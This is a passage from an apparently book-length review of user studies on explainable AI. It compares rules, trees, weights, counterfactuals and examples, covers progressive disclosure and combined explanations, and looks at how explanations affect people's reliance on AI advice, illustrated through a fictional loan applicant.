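Rules showed no significant advantage in the insulin experiment when participants had to predict the system's advice in 30 new situations (p = 0.264 across the three groups). (Van der Waa and colleagues print the same F statistic for this result as for the naming task, so the p-values are safer to rely on.) With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, most participants who had seen explanations said they had difficulty applying them to new situations.

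*Rules or Weights?* is a much larger test of prediction. It compares two global explanations, a decision tree and a list of weights. The weights are the numbers a formula multiplies the features by, such as the lender's 0.1, −0.2 and 0.5. Rawshan and colleagues trained one neural network to grade wine as high or low quality and another to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, each from six features. They then fitted a tree and a weighted sum to imitate each network.

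Each of the 340 participants worked with the tree, the weights or a hybrid, which meant one or the other at random on each trial. In the first session, they predicted the network's answer for 40 cases, with the explanation visible for some and hidden for others, and got feedback after each. In the second, they tried to change the network's answer in 40 cases by altering one feature. (Rawshan and colleagues report 27,600 trials, slightly more than the 27,200 that 340 people doing 80 each would produce.)

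Guessing would get half of the predictions right. The tree and the weights each agreed with the network in 90 per cent of cases, so someone who followed either one perfectly would score 90 per cent. The table gives the percentage of successful answers in the three direct comparisons where one explanation clearly did better.

| Task | Tree | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the mushroom answer, explanation visible | 78.7 | 65.6 |
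| Predict the wine answer, explanation hidden | 63.9 | 72.3 |
| Change the wine answer | 26.8 | 43.6 |

Hiding the tree lowered accuracy from 78.7 to 63.9 per cent for mushrooms and from 74.8 to 63.9 per cent for wine. Hiding the weights or the hybrid's explanations made no significant difference. Using three tree levels instead of two, or six weights instead of three, also made no significant difference.

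Rawshan and colleagues attribute the contrast between the datasets partly to how their features combine. In the wine data, the features' effects come closer to adding up, which suits weights, while the mushroom data has more effects that a weighted sum can't capture. But the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree, which alone may have made it easier to read.

Another 300 people, 47 per cent of the 640 who tried, failed what Rawshan and colleagues call a straightforward comprehension check and did not take part. Ana's lender can't screen its applicants, so it should expect lower scores than these. The check could also have affected the comparison. If more people failed it with the tree than with the weights, those who remained in the tree group would be unusually good readers.

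Hase and Bansal tested more forms of explanation on fewer people. Their 32 students had all taken a course in computing or statistics, so they were not strictly lay users. The students predicted a model's answers about people's incomes or film reviews, before and after seeing explanations. The table shows the change in their accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns of figures group the answers by data, and the last two group the same answers by task.

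| Explanation | Incomes | Film reviews | New cases | Edited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (feature scores) | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors (rules) | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Steps to a counterfactual | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these 20 changes are statistically significant: the one for LIME with incomes (p = 0.014) and the one for prototypes with edited cases (p = 0.032). About one in 20 would be significant by chance even if none of the explanations helped.

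This experiment is weak evidence that LIME beats Anchors on tabular data, though other researchers often cite it for that. The 95 per cent interval for LIME's gain runs from about 2 to 20 points, and the one for Anchors from about −4 to 14. The six-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. Each combination of method and data had only about four test-takers, so the experiment could detect only large effects.

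### How people used the tree and the weights

Before their main study, Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while using both explanations, and identified seven strategies, three for predicting an answer and four for changing one. The table shows these strategies applied to Ana. The weights come from the lender's formula, and the tree is the surrogate whose first split is whether the debt share is at least 38 per cent.

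| Strategy | Used with | What someone would do with Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Rough arithmetic | Weights | Work out about +0.6, −2 and +0.5, and predict a refusal |
| Adding up impressions | Weights | Notice that her debt share is high, remember that this counts heavily against her, and predict a refusal |
| Tracing the path | Tree | Answer "yes" to the debt question and "no" to "eight years in the job?", and arrive at a refusal |
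| Arithmetic in reverse | Weights | Divide the missing 0.9 points by 0.2, and lower her debt share by 4.5 points |
| Impressions in reverse | Weights | Lower her debt share until it feels like enough |
| Crossing a threshold | Tree | Move her debt share below 38 per cent, or her time in the job to eight years |
| Repeating an earlier change | Either | Make the same change as for a previous applicant |

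People had trouble with the arithmetic when the total was close to zero. One student said of these cases that "the exact math involved is too complicated for me". People who traced the tree from memory sometimes recalled the wrong feature or compared a figure with the wrong threshold.

To find out which strategies the online participants used, Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM (Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model), a computer simulation of a person using these explanations. It has three main parts.

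The first is a memory, which stores every weight, threshold and branch as a separate item. An item's activation is

activation = ln( Σ 1/√t ) − mismatches + noise

Here t is the time since each past use of the item, and mismatches is the number of ways the item differs from what the person is trying to recall. Without mismatches or noise, an item used once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of −2.3. If the person also used it 4 seconds ago, the activation is −0.5. The simulated person can recall an item only if its activation is above a threshold.

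This helps explain why trees are harder to remember than weights. To follow a path through two questions, the simulated person has to recall a feature, a threshold and a branch for each question, and then the final answer. If each of these seven recalls had a 90 per cent chance of success, the person would recall the whole path correctly only 48 per cent of the time. Forgetting a weight matters less. For example, someone who forgot the weight for income would still get −1.5 for Ana and correctly predict a refusal.

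The second part turns evidence into an answer and a response time. For weights, the evidence is

|sum of the contributions| / sum of their sizes

For Ana, this ratio is 0.9 / 3.1, or 0.29. For the lender's typical refused applicant, it is 1 because all three features count against them. The closer the ratio is to zero, the slower and less reliable the simulated answer.

The third part chooses a strategy by weighing its chance of success against the time it takes:

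value = chance of success − γ × expected time

A high γ describes someone who would rather be quick than right.

Rawshan and colleagues fitted CoXAM to each participant's answers. Its average accuracy in the prediction task was then close to people's, with a correlation of 0.91 across 12 conditions and a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. The match was weaker when people had to change the answer, with a correlation of 0.72 and a typical error of 5.5 points. Because CoXAM had already been fitted to these participants' answers, the figures don't show that it could predict which of two new explanations people would understand better.

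In the simulation, adding up impressions of the wine gave the right answer 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 48.1 per cent for rough arithmetic. For mushrooms, arithmetic was more accurate, at 62.7 per cent compared with 52.8 per cent. Rawshan and colleagues think this is because the wine task involved larger values, which made the sums harder to do mentally. If they are right, a lender that shows its weights should use small round numbers. The simulated people in the hybrid group mostly traced the tree. They did so even for wine, where adding up impressions was slightly more accurate, because tracing took 9.1 seconds instead of 11.1.

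### Changing a prediction

People can understand how a model reaches an answer without knowing how to change it. Even with weights, participants changed the model's answer about wine in fewer than half of their attempts. For mushrooms, the type of explanation made no significant difference.

Ana's case shows how a tree can mislead someone who wants a different decision. According to the lender's tree, a debt share of 37 per cent would get her the loan, but her score under the formula would be −0.3, which is still a refusal. Eight years in the job would give her a score of 0.6, which is enough. The tree makes both changes look equally good because its thresholds only approximate the formula. Weights show how much each change would add to her score, so she can work out that she needs to lower her debt share by 4.5 points.

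CoXAM's runs for the wine task fit this explanation. Crossing one of the tree's thresholds rarely changed the network's answer, and simulated people succeeded more often when they went well past the apparent boundary. According to the simulation, about 43 per cent of the tree group's attempts repeated an earlier change, which was the least successful strategy. Rawshan and colleagues always ran this session second, so participants had already practised with their explanation. Someone seeing it for the first time would probably do worse.

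Hase and Bansal give an example of a local rule failing in a similar way. A model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The researchers then changed several words, including "bittersweet", which became "teary". The anchor no longer applied, so it did not help people predict the new answer, which was negative. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this question were correct after people had seen an explanation.

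Prototypes helped most with edited cases like this one, but the examples may not be the only reason. Each prototype could come with a list of the features that made it similar to the case, so this was partly a feature explanation. The prototypes also explained a different model, which the researchers had built to classify cases by their similarity to prototypes. Finally, people could see the prototype while they answered. Prototypes didn't help when people had to remember what they had learned and apply it to new cases.

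### Changing only the layout

Rules and weights usually contain different information, so comparing them tests more than presentation. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) took all their explanations from the same source and varied mainly their presentation. They asked 213 people to boil eggs on an imaginary machine with six settings, such as the egg's mass and the altitude. An AI recommended settings that were slightly off, and participants had five attempts per egg to correct them.

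Each participant first cooked three eggs without an explanation and then three with one. The explanation showed which settings to leave alone and which to adjust. One group saw it as a bar chart, one as rules with ranges, and one as a short text with the same ranges. Participants cooked 185 of 639 eggs (29 per cent) perfectly without explanations and 344 of 639 (54 per cent) with them. The three formats did not differ significantly in success (p = 0.47) or in the number of attempts people needed (p = 0.89).

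The round without explanations always came first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, although participants never cooked the same egg twice. The result also doesn't prove that the formats are equally good, since the study could have missed small differences. And participants could succeed by trying values in the recommended range without understanding why they worked. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping. Layout may matter little when the advice is much the same, but a tree and a list of weights give different advice.

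### Feeling that one understands

Users' ratings of their own understanding are not enough to decide which form to use. In the insulin experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, people who saw rules rated their understanding higher than people who saw no explanation (p = 0.001), but they were no better at predicting the system's advice. Across all participants, rated understanding had almost no correlation with correct predictions (−0.007).

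Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation with a no-explanation control. The 286 participants read short stories and answered a question about the person in each, with a suggestion from a virtual agent. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves. Participants then rated how explainable the agent was in a 30-question survey, with up to seven points per question.

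Counterfactuals got the highest average rating, at 177, followed by past cases at 172, feature importance at 167, decision trees at 164, no explanation at 158 and a table of probabilities at 145. Most of these gaps are too small to mean much, but the probabilities were rated significantly lower than every other kind of explanation, and counterfactuals were rated significantly higher than no explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and its correlation with the ratings was only 0.15.

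Participants' opinions don't clearly favor one form either. In a loan study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 12 participants described rules as useful and easy to understand, 11 described examples as easy and quick to compare, and 8 found feature explanations helpful and clear. The students in Hase and Bansal's study gave prototypes the lowest rating of the five methods for the income data, even though prototypes were the only method that clearly helped with edited cases.

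An explanation can also persuade people to follow advice without helping them make better decisions. In a second experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, with another 45 people, the system's advice was wrong a third of the time. People followed it more often with examples (p < 0.001) or rules (p = 0.049) than with no explanation, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions (p = 0.192). The result for rules is borderline and comes from an analysis that left out one person who had rarely followed the advice.

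### Why the results conflict

The first reason is the **shape of the data**. Three weights describe the lender's original formula exactly, while a tree can only approximate it, but a rule describes the extra one-point deduction more easily. A study that uses only one dataset may therefore measure how well each form suits that dataset rather than how well people understand the form.

The same explanation can help users with one task but not another. Ana can easily name the two features in her anchor (a debt share of at least 40 per cent and at most five years in the job). But if she lowers her debt share to 39 per cent so that the rule no longer applies, she will still score −0.7.

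Results also depend on whether the explanation stays visible. For mushrooms, people with the tree did 14.8 points better when they could see it. Trees will therefore tend to do better in studies that keep explanations on screen, and weights in studies that remove them. However, people don't always remember feature scores, as *CoAX* showed in its forest task.

Finally, **prior knowledge** can hide or exaggerate a form's benefits. If people can already guess the decisive fact, as many could with insulin, they learn little from an explanation. Hase and Bansal's students had studied computing or statistics, which probably made LIME's numbers easier to use. *Rules or Weights?* screened out people who struggled with the basics. All three samples differ from a lender's applicants, who may know a lot about their own finances but nothing about weighted sums.

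### Which form to choose

These recommendations follow from the comparisons above, but the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

| What the user needs to do | Best choice | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Name the facts behind a decision | A short rule | Fairly firm. Two experiments agree, one with the explanation in view and one without |
| Predict new cases with the explanation in view, when features interact or have thresholds | A small tree | Moderate. The lead was 13 points, but on one dataset and with a slightly smaller tree |
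| Predict new cases from memory, when the features roughly add up | Weights | Moderate. The lead was 8 points, on one dataset |
| Work out what to change | A counterfactual or range that the software has checked; otherwise weights | Moderate for weights over a tree, which led by 17 points on one dataset. None of these studies compared weights with a checked counterfactual on this task |
| Learn how the model behaves by comparing cases | Examples, but only with the important features marked | Weak. Examples alone did not help with insulin, and the prototypes that helped also came with feature scores |
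| Use the same information as a chart, a rule or a text | Whichever the intended users read most easily | Moderate. A study of 213 people found no difference, but could have missed a small one |

Ana wants to know how to get the loan, so the lender should give her a counterfactual or a range. She can keep the letter, so she doesn't need to remember the explanation, and she doesn't need to work anything out. This avoids the main difficulties people had with both trees and weights.

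A loan officer who answers applicants' questions by phone, without the model on screen, should learn the original formula's three weights. If the lender brings back its one-point deduction, the officer will also need to learn that as a rule.

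## Ordering and combining the forms

A loan officer who learns the lender's three weights before its one-point deduction goes from the general case to the exception. The lender has to choose an order for what it tells Ana too. It could put everything about her refusal on one page, or start with a short explanation and let her ask for more. It also has to decide which forms to combine, since a second form may answer another of her questions or may only give her something else to misread.

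### Showing more on request

Software designers call the second approach *progressive disclosure*. Early word processors hid their advanced controls so that beginners would make fewer mistakes. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) proposed doing the same with explanations, after two studies of a program that rated how positive or negative a text was.

The program added up weights for the words it recognised. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text, while the other also coloured each word as the person typed it. In the first study, 74 people used both. Beforehand, they expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate. Afterwards, they were evenly split, with 37 preferring each version. Thirteen people found the colours distracting, although a workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions.

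About a quarter of the people who preferred the gauge did so because they thought it took the context of their writing into account, although both versions used the same word weights. The colours also exposed the program's mistakes. One person had used "isolated" to express their most negative thought, but the program marked the word as unimportant.

In the second study, six of the 12 students saw the colours as they typed. The other six saw them only after they had finished writing and pressed a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Several students wanted to see only the most emotional words. Four thought the colours contradicted the gauge. Some of them expected the gauge to show the ratio of positive to negative words, but one strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones. One student wanted to press the button again to find out why the program worked that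 way.

That request suggested a sequence in which the first press would show a sentence about the method, the second the few most important words, and later presses the remaining words and details of the model. For a medical risk score, Springer and Whittaker suggest starting with the score and a short explanation, then adding the main features, then similar patients, and finally a tool for trying out changes. They did not test either sequence. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) proposes a similar order, with a plain-language summary first and details on request, and also leaves testing to future work.

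Springer and Whittaker also think users may benefit from simple feedback that hides possible errors at first. This would be a bad idea for Ana, because if the lender has the wrong salary on file, hiding her figures makes the refusal look sounder than it is. The lender can explain its reasoning later, but it should show her the data immediately.

*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* tested the order experimentally. People saw either a summary or a detailed explanation of an AI's training data, either all at once or in stages. Those who got the details in stages took in much more, but reported about the same mental load as people who saw summaries. Those who got all the details at once did not consistently criticise the system better than people with summaries. Participants preferred the summaries, but this did not mean they evaluated the system better.

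Staging helped much more with detailed explanations than with summaries, which is a reason to be cautious about using it for Ana, whose three figures might fit on one page. People also don't always like explanations that appear and disappear. In *Less or More* (2025), a study of AI recommendations on very small devices, people were less satisfied with structured explanations that adapted to them than with unstructured ones that were always on screen.

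In a smaller study, *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) compared showing three explanations one after another with showing them together in DashAI, a tool for building models without programming. The explanations were a feature-shape chart, a ranking of features by importance, and SHAP scores for one case. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two arrangements (p = 0.38). But each arrangement had only ten participants, half of them experts, and the study did not test whether participants understood the model. It therefore gives designers little reason to choose either arrangement.

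### A general explanation with corrections

Progressive disclosure can also apply within a single explanation. In *Incremental XAI*, Jessica Bo, Pan Hao and Brian Lim give people a simple formula for typical cases, then a few corrections for unusual ones. They compare this to physics lessons, where students learn Newton's laws for ordinary speeds before relativity for very high ones.

Suppose Ana's lender adopts a new model that is more lenient about the debts of high earners. The old formula still applies to incomes below 60 thousand, but from 60 thousand upwards each percentage point of debt share counts for 0.1 instead of 0.2. Ana still scores −0.9. Her sister, who earns 60 thousand and has a debt share of 40 per cent and five years in the job, now scores 1.5 instead of 0.5. The lender could explain this model in four ways.

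| Explanation | What people would see | Weights to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Global | One formula for everyone, with a compromise weight for debt share, such as −0.17 | 3 |
| Subglobal | Two separate formulas, one for incomes below 60 thousand and one for the rest | 6 |
| Incremental | The old formula, plus "from 60 thousand, add 0.1 to the weight for debt share" | 4 |
| Local | A new formula for each applicant | 3 per applicant |

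The global formula is the shortest, but it gives Ana −0.6 and her sister 0.8, so it is wrong about both. The incremental formula is right about both and needs only one more number.

To find the corrections, the software divides the cases at a threshold on one feature and treats the larger group as typical. It then looks for the weights w and corrections Δw that minimise

Σ (explanation − model)² + λ × Σ |Δw|

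The first part penalizes unfaithfulness. The second penalizes every correction, so the software drops those that make the explanation only slightly more faithful. If the model also gave high earners a weight of 0.11 for income instead of 0.1, the software might leave out that correction. The explanation would then misstate the sister's score by 0.2, but people would have one fewer number to learn.

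Bo and colleagues measured how far each kind of explanation was from the predictions of a random forest. The average errors were as follows.

| Prediction | Global | Incremental | Subglobal | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House price (thousands of dollars) | 68.4 | 53.8 | 48.5 | 32.4 |
| Risk of heart disease (percentage points) | 18.2 | 15.7 | 15.5 | 8.9 |
| Fuel economy (miles per gallon) | 1.91 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 0.53 |

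Incremental explanations were much more faithful than global ones for houses and cars, and slightly less faithful than subglobal ones in every case. A lender could also avoid the problem by using such a formula as its model. This would have raised the average error for house prices only from $132,500 to $139,800, but it would have lowered accuracy for heart disease from 85 to 71 per cent.

The researchers then tested the explanations on 160 people, excluding another 336 who failed the screening questions. Each participant saw one kind of explanation for 30 houses, some typical and some large. In the incremental version, an extra thousand square feet added $95,000 to the price of a typical house, with a correction of another $120,000 for a large one. For each house, participants first estimated the AI's price with the weights hidden. They then saw the explanation and estimated again before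 seeing the AI's actual price.

When the explanation was visible, people with the global formula were off by $145,000 on average, compared with $66,000 for the other three groups together. When it was hidden, they were off by $270,000, compared with $173,000 for the others. So one correction for large houses improved accuracy considerably. People with incremental explanations and people with the global formula both took about 47 seconds to make an estimate from memory, while the other two groups took about 56 seconds.

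The evidence that corrections are easier to remember is weaker. When participants had to recall the weights at the end, the only notable difference was in the formula's constant term. People with incremental explanations recalled it better than those with global or local ones, but not significantly better than those with two separate formulas. Participants also did not rate any kind of explanation as more helpful than the others. Because everyone saw a random selection of houses, the experiment did not test the order in the physics analogy, in which students master the typical cases before the exceptions.

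### When to take the explanation away

In the three groups with better explanations, errors were also more than twice as large when the weights were hidden and people estimated without the explanation. Some of that gap may be due to the order, since the second estimate gave people another try at the same house.

Local explanations supported people about as well as incremental and subglobal ones while they were on screen. Once they were hidden, people who had learned from them did worse on large houses than those who had learned from the other two. (Bo and colleagues' text gives $104,600 both as the average error and as the size of the advantage, so it is unclear how much worse.)

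The lender should leave Ana's explanation available for as long as she might reapply, but the loan officer who answers the phone needs to manage without one. The lender could train the officer with the same routine as the experiment:

1. Show the three weights with every case until the officer can use them.
2. Hide them, ask for a prediction, then show the weights and the decision.
3. Add high earners and their correction once the officer can predict typical cases.
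4. Stop showing the weights when the officer gets 15 of 20 new cases right, and test again a month later.

If users do badly on the second test, designers should show the weights again. This routine is based on scaffolding, but none of these experiments compared gradually withdrawing an explanation with leaving it in place. The best time to withdraw an explanation probably also depends on its form, since people found decision trees harder to recall than to read.

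### Rules and scores side by side

Designers often combine forms. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that six of the ten studies using rules combined them with another kind of explanation, as did six of the eight using counterfactuals. The usual argument is that each form fills a gap in the others, but users still have to work out how the forms fit together.

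In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) put feature scores from three methods next to rules taken from the same random forest. Colours show whether each range of a feature pushes the prediction up or down, and squares show how many rules mention that range. They tried it on a well-known set of 1,000 German credit applications. Both the scores and the rules linked savings below 100 Deutschmarks to bad risk. For other instalment plans, all three scoring methods showed the same direction of effect, but the rules showed the opposite.

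Both sides of such a conflict can be right, because they measure different things. The squares count rules, including rules deep inside a tree that may affect hardly anyone, while the scores measure how much the prediction changes. An expert may find the mismatch a useful warning, but a lay user could easily take it as proof that the system contradicts itself.

After a walkthrough, three specialists tried the display with weather data. All three said they could tell which features drove a prediction, but only one said they understood why the model had made it. The two with a background in explanation methods could relate the rules to the scores fairly easily. The third, a meteorologist who knew less about these methods, found the connection less intuitive. Three people are too few to show how common the problem is, but Ana knows less about these methods than the meteorologist and will not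 get a walkthrough. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues suggest adding plain-language summaries or a guided tour for people like her.

Even Ana's simple explanations can seem to conflict. Her feature explanation tells her that her income counted in her favour, while a counterfactual tells her that she would have got the loan with a higher one. She might reasonably ask whether her income was good or bad. The lender can settle this in a sentence: *Your income is above average, which helped, but not enough to make up for your debts.*

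### Adding context, examples and more counterfactuals

Clara Bove tested larger combinations on people with no expertise in AI. In the first experiment in her *Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique* (2023), 80 people advised a fictional customer about the price of her car insurance. They all saw feature scores on cards. One group saw only these cards, a second also got context, such as background on the model and on insurance, a third could also explore an interactive display and example cases, and a fourth got everything.

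| Version | Correct answers, out of 22 | Satisfaction, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| Scores and exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| Scores and context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| All three | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Context and exploration both made people significantly more satisfied. Neither significantly improved understanding, though context came close (p = 0.06). People liked the fullest version best, so a designer who asked only for their opinions would have chosen it, but those who got context without exploration gave the most correct answers. Results on exploration vary between studies, however. Ma describes an experiment with 199 people in which an interactive display improved understanding of a university admissions algorithm.

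In Bove's second experiment, which concerned a loan refusal, 109 participants saw one counterfactual, 23 counterfactuals, or 23 with sorting tools and ratings of how feasible each change was. On seven questions that all the groups could answer, people with one counterfactual averaged 4.16 correct answers. Those with 23 averaged 5.14 without the tools and 5.0 with them, both significantly higher than with one. The tools did not significantly improve understanding or satisfaction over the 23 counterfactuals alone, though ten people with the tools picked out the most feasible changes, compared with four without.

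Having more cards also led fifteen people to think, mistakenly, that changes from different cards belonged together. One concluded that the applicant should have asked for a smaller loan, found a new job *and* waited ten years. In each of the groups with 23 cards, 17 people found the explanations complex, but with only one card, 11 people felt they had received no explanation at all.

Ana could make the same mistake with just three cards. If she lowered her debt share to 35.5 per cent, raised her income to 55 thousand and stayed in her job until she had been there 6.8 years, she would score 1.8, although any one of those changes would have been enough. The experiment tested nothing between one and 23 counterfactuals, so it doesn't show how many are best, but it is a good reason to offer a few and to print "or" between them.

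### Reading alone or together

*Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) tested an explanation of a system that the Austrian employment agency had planned to use to score job-seekers' chances of finding work. The 43 participants knew little about AI. The explanation consisted of 36 question-and-answer cards at three levels of detail, covering the data, the system's workings, its use and its political background. Participants got the basic cards and could ask for the rest. Twelve worked alone and 31 worked in eight groups.

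People working alone answered about three of four questions about a fictional job-seeker correctly, compared with about two for people in groups. Those working alone read more intensively, and many calculated the job-seeker's exact score, which no group did, but they missed hearing other people's views. Group members helped each other interpret the cards and argued about whether the system was fair. In one group, a card about two job-seekers prompted a discussion of why a woman with a degree had a 30 per cent chance of employment when a man who had only finished compulsory schooling had a 52 per cent chance. The researchers did not assign people to the two settings at random, so differences between the participants may explain part of the gap in scores.

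The layers caused trouble for one group of four, all of whom had degrees. The basic cards gave only rough weights, and the exact ones were on a deeper card. The group tried to calculate the score but couldn't see which values to use, wondered why the general weights differed from the exact calculation, and ended up guessing. In the two groups made up mostly of job-seekers, some people gave up, and one blamed herself for being "too stupid". So the explanation worked worst for some of the people the system would have scored.

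A lender should therefore keep everything a task requires on the same layer, mark rounded figures as rounded, and say where to find the exact ones. It can also make the explanation easy to print or forward, so that Ana can read it alone and then go through it with her sister or a debt adviser.

### More forms or fewer

Ana could benefit from more forms because she has several questions and no single form answers them all. Some of Bove's participants felt that a counterfactual alone explained nothing.

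The usual objection to combining forms is that several are too much to take in. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which people given a lot of information performed no better than people given little. But explanations don't always add to the effort. In the egg-boiling experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, people reported less mental demand with an explanation than without one, though they had also had more practice by the time they received it.

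The better reason to limit the number of forms is that people misread them. Bove's participants combined separate suggestions, the students using the mood program saw contradictions that weren't there, and the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed still misread explanations when they saw three together. Combining features with examples may also change how often people follow an AI's advice, which matters more for loan officers than for Ana. A lender should therefore add a form only when it answers a question applicants ask, and should explain how it fits with what they have already seen.

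### Ana's refusal on three screens

Under the lender's original formula, the first screen could read: *We can't offer you this loan. Any one of these changes would be enough: a debt share of 35.5 per cent or less, 6.8 years in your job, or an income of 49.5 thousand with your current debt payments. We used an income of 46 thousand, a debt share of 40 per cent and five years in your job. If any of these is wrong, tell us here.* A note would define "debt share".

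The counterfactuals come first because Ana most wants to know how to get the loan. The tool for trying out changes comes last in Springer and Whittaker's medical example, where a patient may want to understand a risk before changing anything. Ana's figures are on the first screen because an error in them would make everything else pointless. To check this screen, the lender could ask applicants how many of the changes they need to make. If some answer "all three", the screen hasn't made the "or" clear enough. The lender could also show volunteers a fictional applicant's payslip and a screen with the wrong salary, and count how many notice the error.

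A button labelled "Why was I refused?" opens the second screen: *The average applicant scores 0 and just qualifies. Compared with that applicant, your debt share took off 2.0 points, your income added 0.6 and your time in the job added 0.5. You scored −0.9.* The sentence saying that Ana's income helped but didn't make up for her debts goes underneath. This screen uses signed scores because Ana needs to know the direction of each effect, and it includes the pass mark so she can see how close she was. The design is failing if readers say that her income counted against her, or that she has to reduce her debts because they have the largest score, when she could also wait.

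The third screen, "How do you treat people like me?", shows Ana's figures next to Ben's and Cara's and highlights Cara's lower debt share. It comes last because it takes the longest to read and only some applicants will want it. To test the highlighting, the lender can ask readers what mainly got Cara the loan. If they mention her extra 2 thousand in income, the highlighting has failed. If applicants phone to ask how the lender treats similar people without having opened this screen, the button needs a better label or a more prominent place. Low use alone is not a problem, since many applicants will have found what they needed on the first screen.

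The lender doesn't need a separate rule for Ana, because the first screen already gives her the limits that matter. It should also try putting all three screens on one page. With so few figures, applicants may understand a single page just as well, and nobody would miss information hidden behind a button.

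## Whether explanations improve users' decisions

Ana's three screens explain a decision that the lender has already made. Suppose the lender instead asks a loan officer to make the final decision, with the formula's output as advice. The officer can know the formula well enough to predict its output for every applicant and still not know whether Ana would repay. Her debts date from an illness she has recovered from, and that may matter more, but the formula doesn't include it. Explanations that teach people how a model works may therefore do little to improve the decisions they make with it, so researchers have to test understanding and decisions separately.

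### Relying on a model too much or too little

Among 100 past applicants whose repayment records the lender knows, the model alone might be right about 80 and the officer alone about 70, but their mistakes would only partly overlap.

| Who is right to begin with | Applicants | Officer's correct final decisions, with the model's output | The same, with a persuasive explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
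| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the model | 20 | 14 | 18 |
| Only the officer | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **82** | **80** |

With the model's output and no explanation, the officer gets 82 right. This is more than either the officer or the model would get right alone, which researchers call complementary performance. An officer who always knew when to trust the model over their own judgment would get 90.

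Underreliance means rejecting the model's output when it is right, and overreliance means accepting it when it is wrong. With the explanation in the last column, the officer follows the model more often, whether it is right or wrong. The officer rejects good advice in 2 cases instead of 6, but abandons a correct judgement in 8 cases instead of 2, and so does no better overall than the model alone.

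The officer also accepts a wrong output in the "neither" row, but would have made the same mistake without the model. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, argue that researchers can't recognise such cases unless they record people's own answers first. They then calculate how often people who start out wrong switch to a correct suggestion, and how often people who start out right resist a wrong one. With an explanation, the officer's first rate rises from 70 to 90 per cent, but the second falls from 80 to 20 per cent.

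In a study published in 2021, Gagan Bansal and seven colleagues had people judge, with an AI's help, whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Explaining the AI's suggestions did not make their judgements more accurate. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) cites this study among several experiments in which explanations made people more likely to follow an AI that was wrong. In van der Waa and colleagues' insulin study, explanations also persuaded people without improving their decisions.

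### Examples that exposed the model's mistakes

Chen, Bansal and colleagues studied how people decide to overrule an AI. Each of the 26 participants guessed either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or which of five professions a short biography described. They judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with an AI's predictions while thinking aloud. Eight of the AI's predictions came with LIME's feature scores and eight with the two most similar cases from the training data. For each similar case, participants saw the AI's prediction and the true answer.

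The AI was right about 10 of the 16 cases, or 62.5 per cent. Adding up the counts for both tasks gives these percentages of correct decisions:

| | No AI | AI with feature scores | AI with similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 70 | 88 | 88 |
| AI wrong | 44 | 21 | 44 |
| All cases | 61 | 62.5 | 71 |

People followed the AI's correct advice equally often whether it was explained with feature scores or with examples. With feature scores, they also followed a lot of its wrong advice and ended up exactly as accurate as the AI. With examples, wrong advice didn't make them less accurate than they had been when working alone, and they achieved complementary performance, meaning that they were more accurate with the AI than either they or the AI were alone.

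The think-aloud recordings suggest three ways people came to overrule the AI. Some already had a firm opinion. One participant, for example, knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and decided to ignore the prediction. Others disagreed with something in the explanation, such as how little weight it gave to a person's age. Still others noticed signs that the AI was unreliable in similar cases.

Feature scores interfered with people's own reading and judgement. In the biographies, coloured highlights covered the text, and one participant complained that they made them "think less". Another scanned the coloured words instead of reading. People who felt unsure of their own judgement often looked for something wrong with the scores, found nothing and deferred to the AI. A few people overruled the AI for a bad reason. They had reached the same correct answer as the AI but abandoned it because they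 disagreed with the exact weight of one feature.

The examples mainly helped by showing when the AI was unreliable. If it had misjudged both similar cases, people could see that it might be misjudging this one too. People had examples in 78 decisions where the AI was wrong. In 23 of these, the AI had also misjudged both similar cases, and people correctly overruled it in 20. In the other 55, they correctly overruled it only 14 times. When the AI was right, it had never misjudged both similar cases, so there were no false warnings.

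Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory, and nearly three-quarters of their participants used machine learning often or considered themselves experts. Nobody saw the AI's predictions without an explanation, so the drop from 44 to 21 per cent could come largely from the predictions themselves, although that wouldn't explain why examples prevented it. Participants' preferences were again a poor guide to which explanations helped them. Ten people preferred examples and eleven preferred feature scores, but seven of those eleven had done better with examples.

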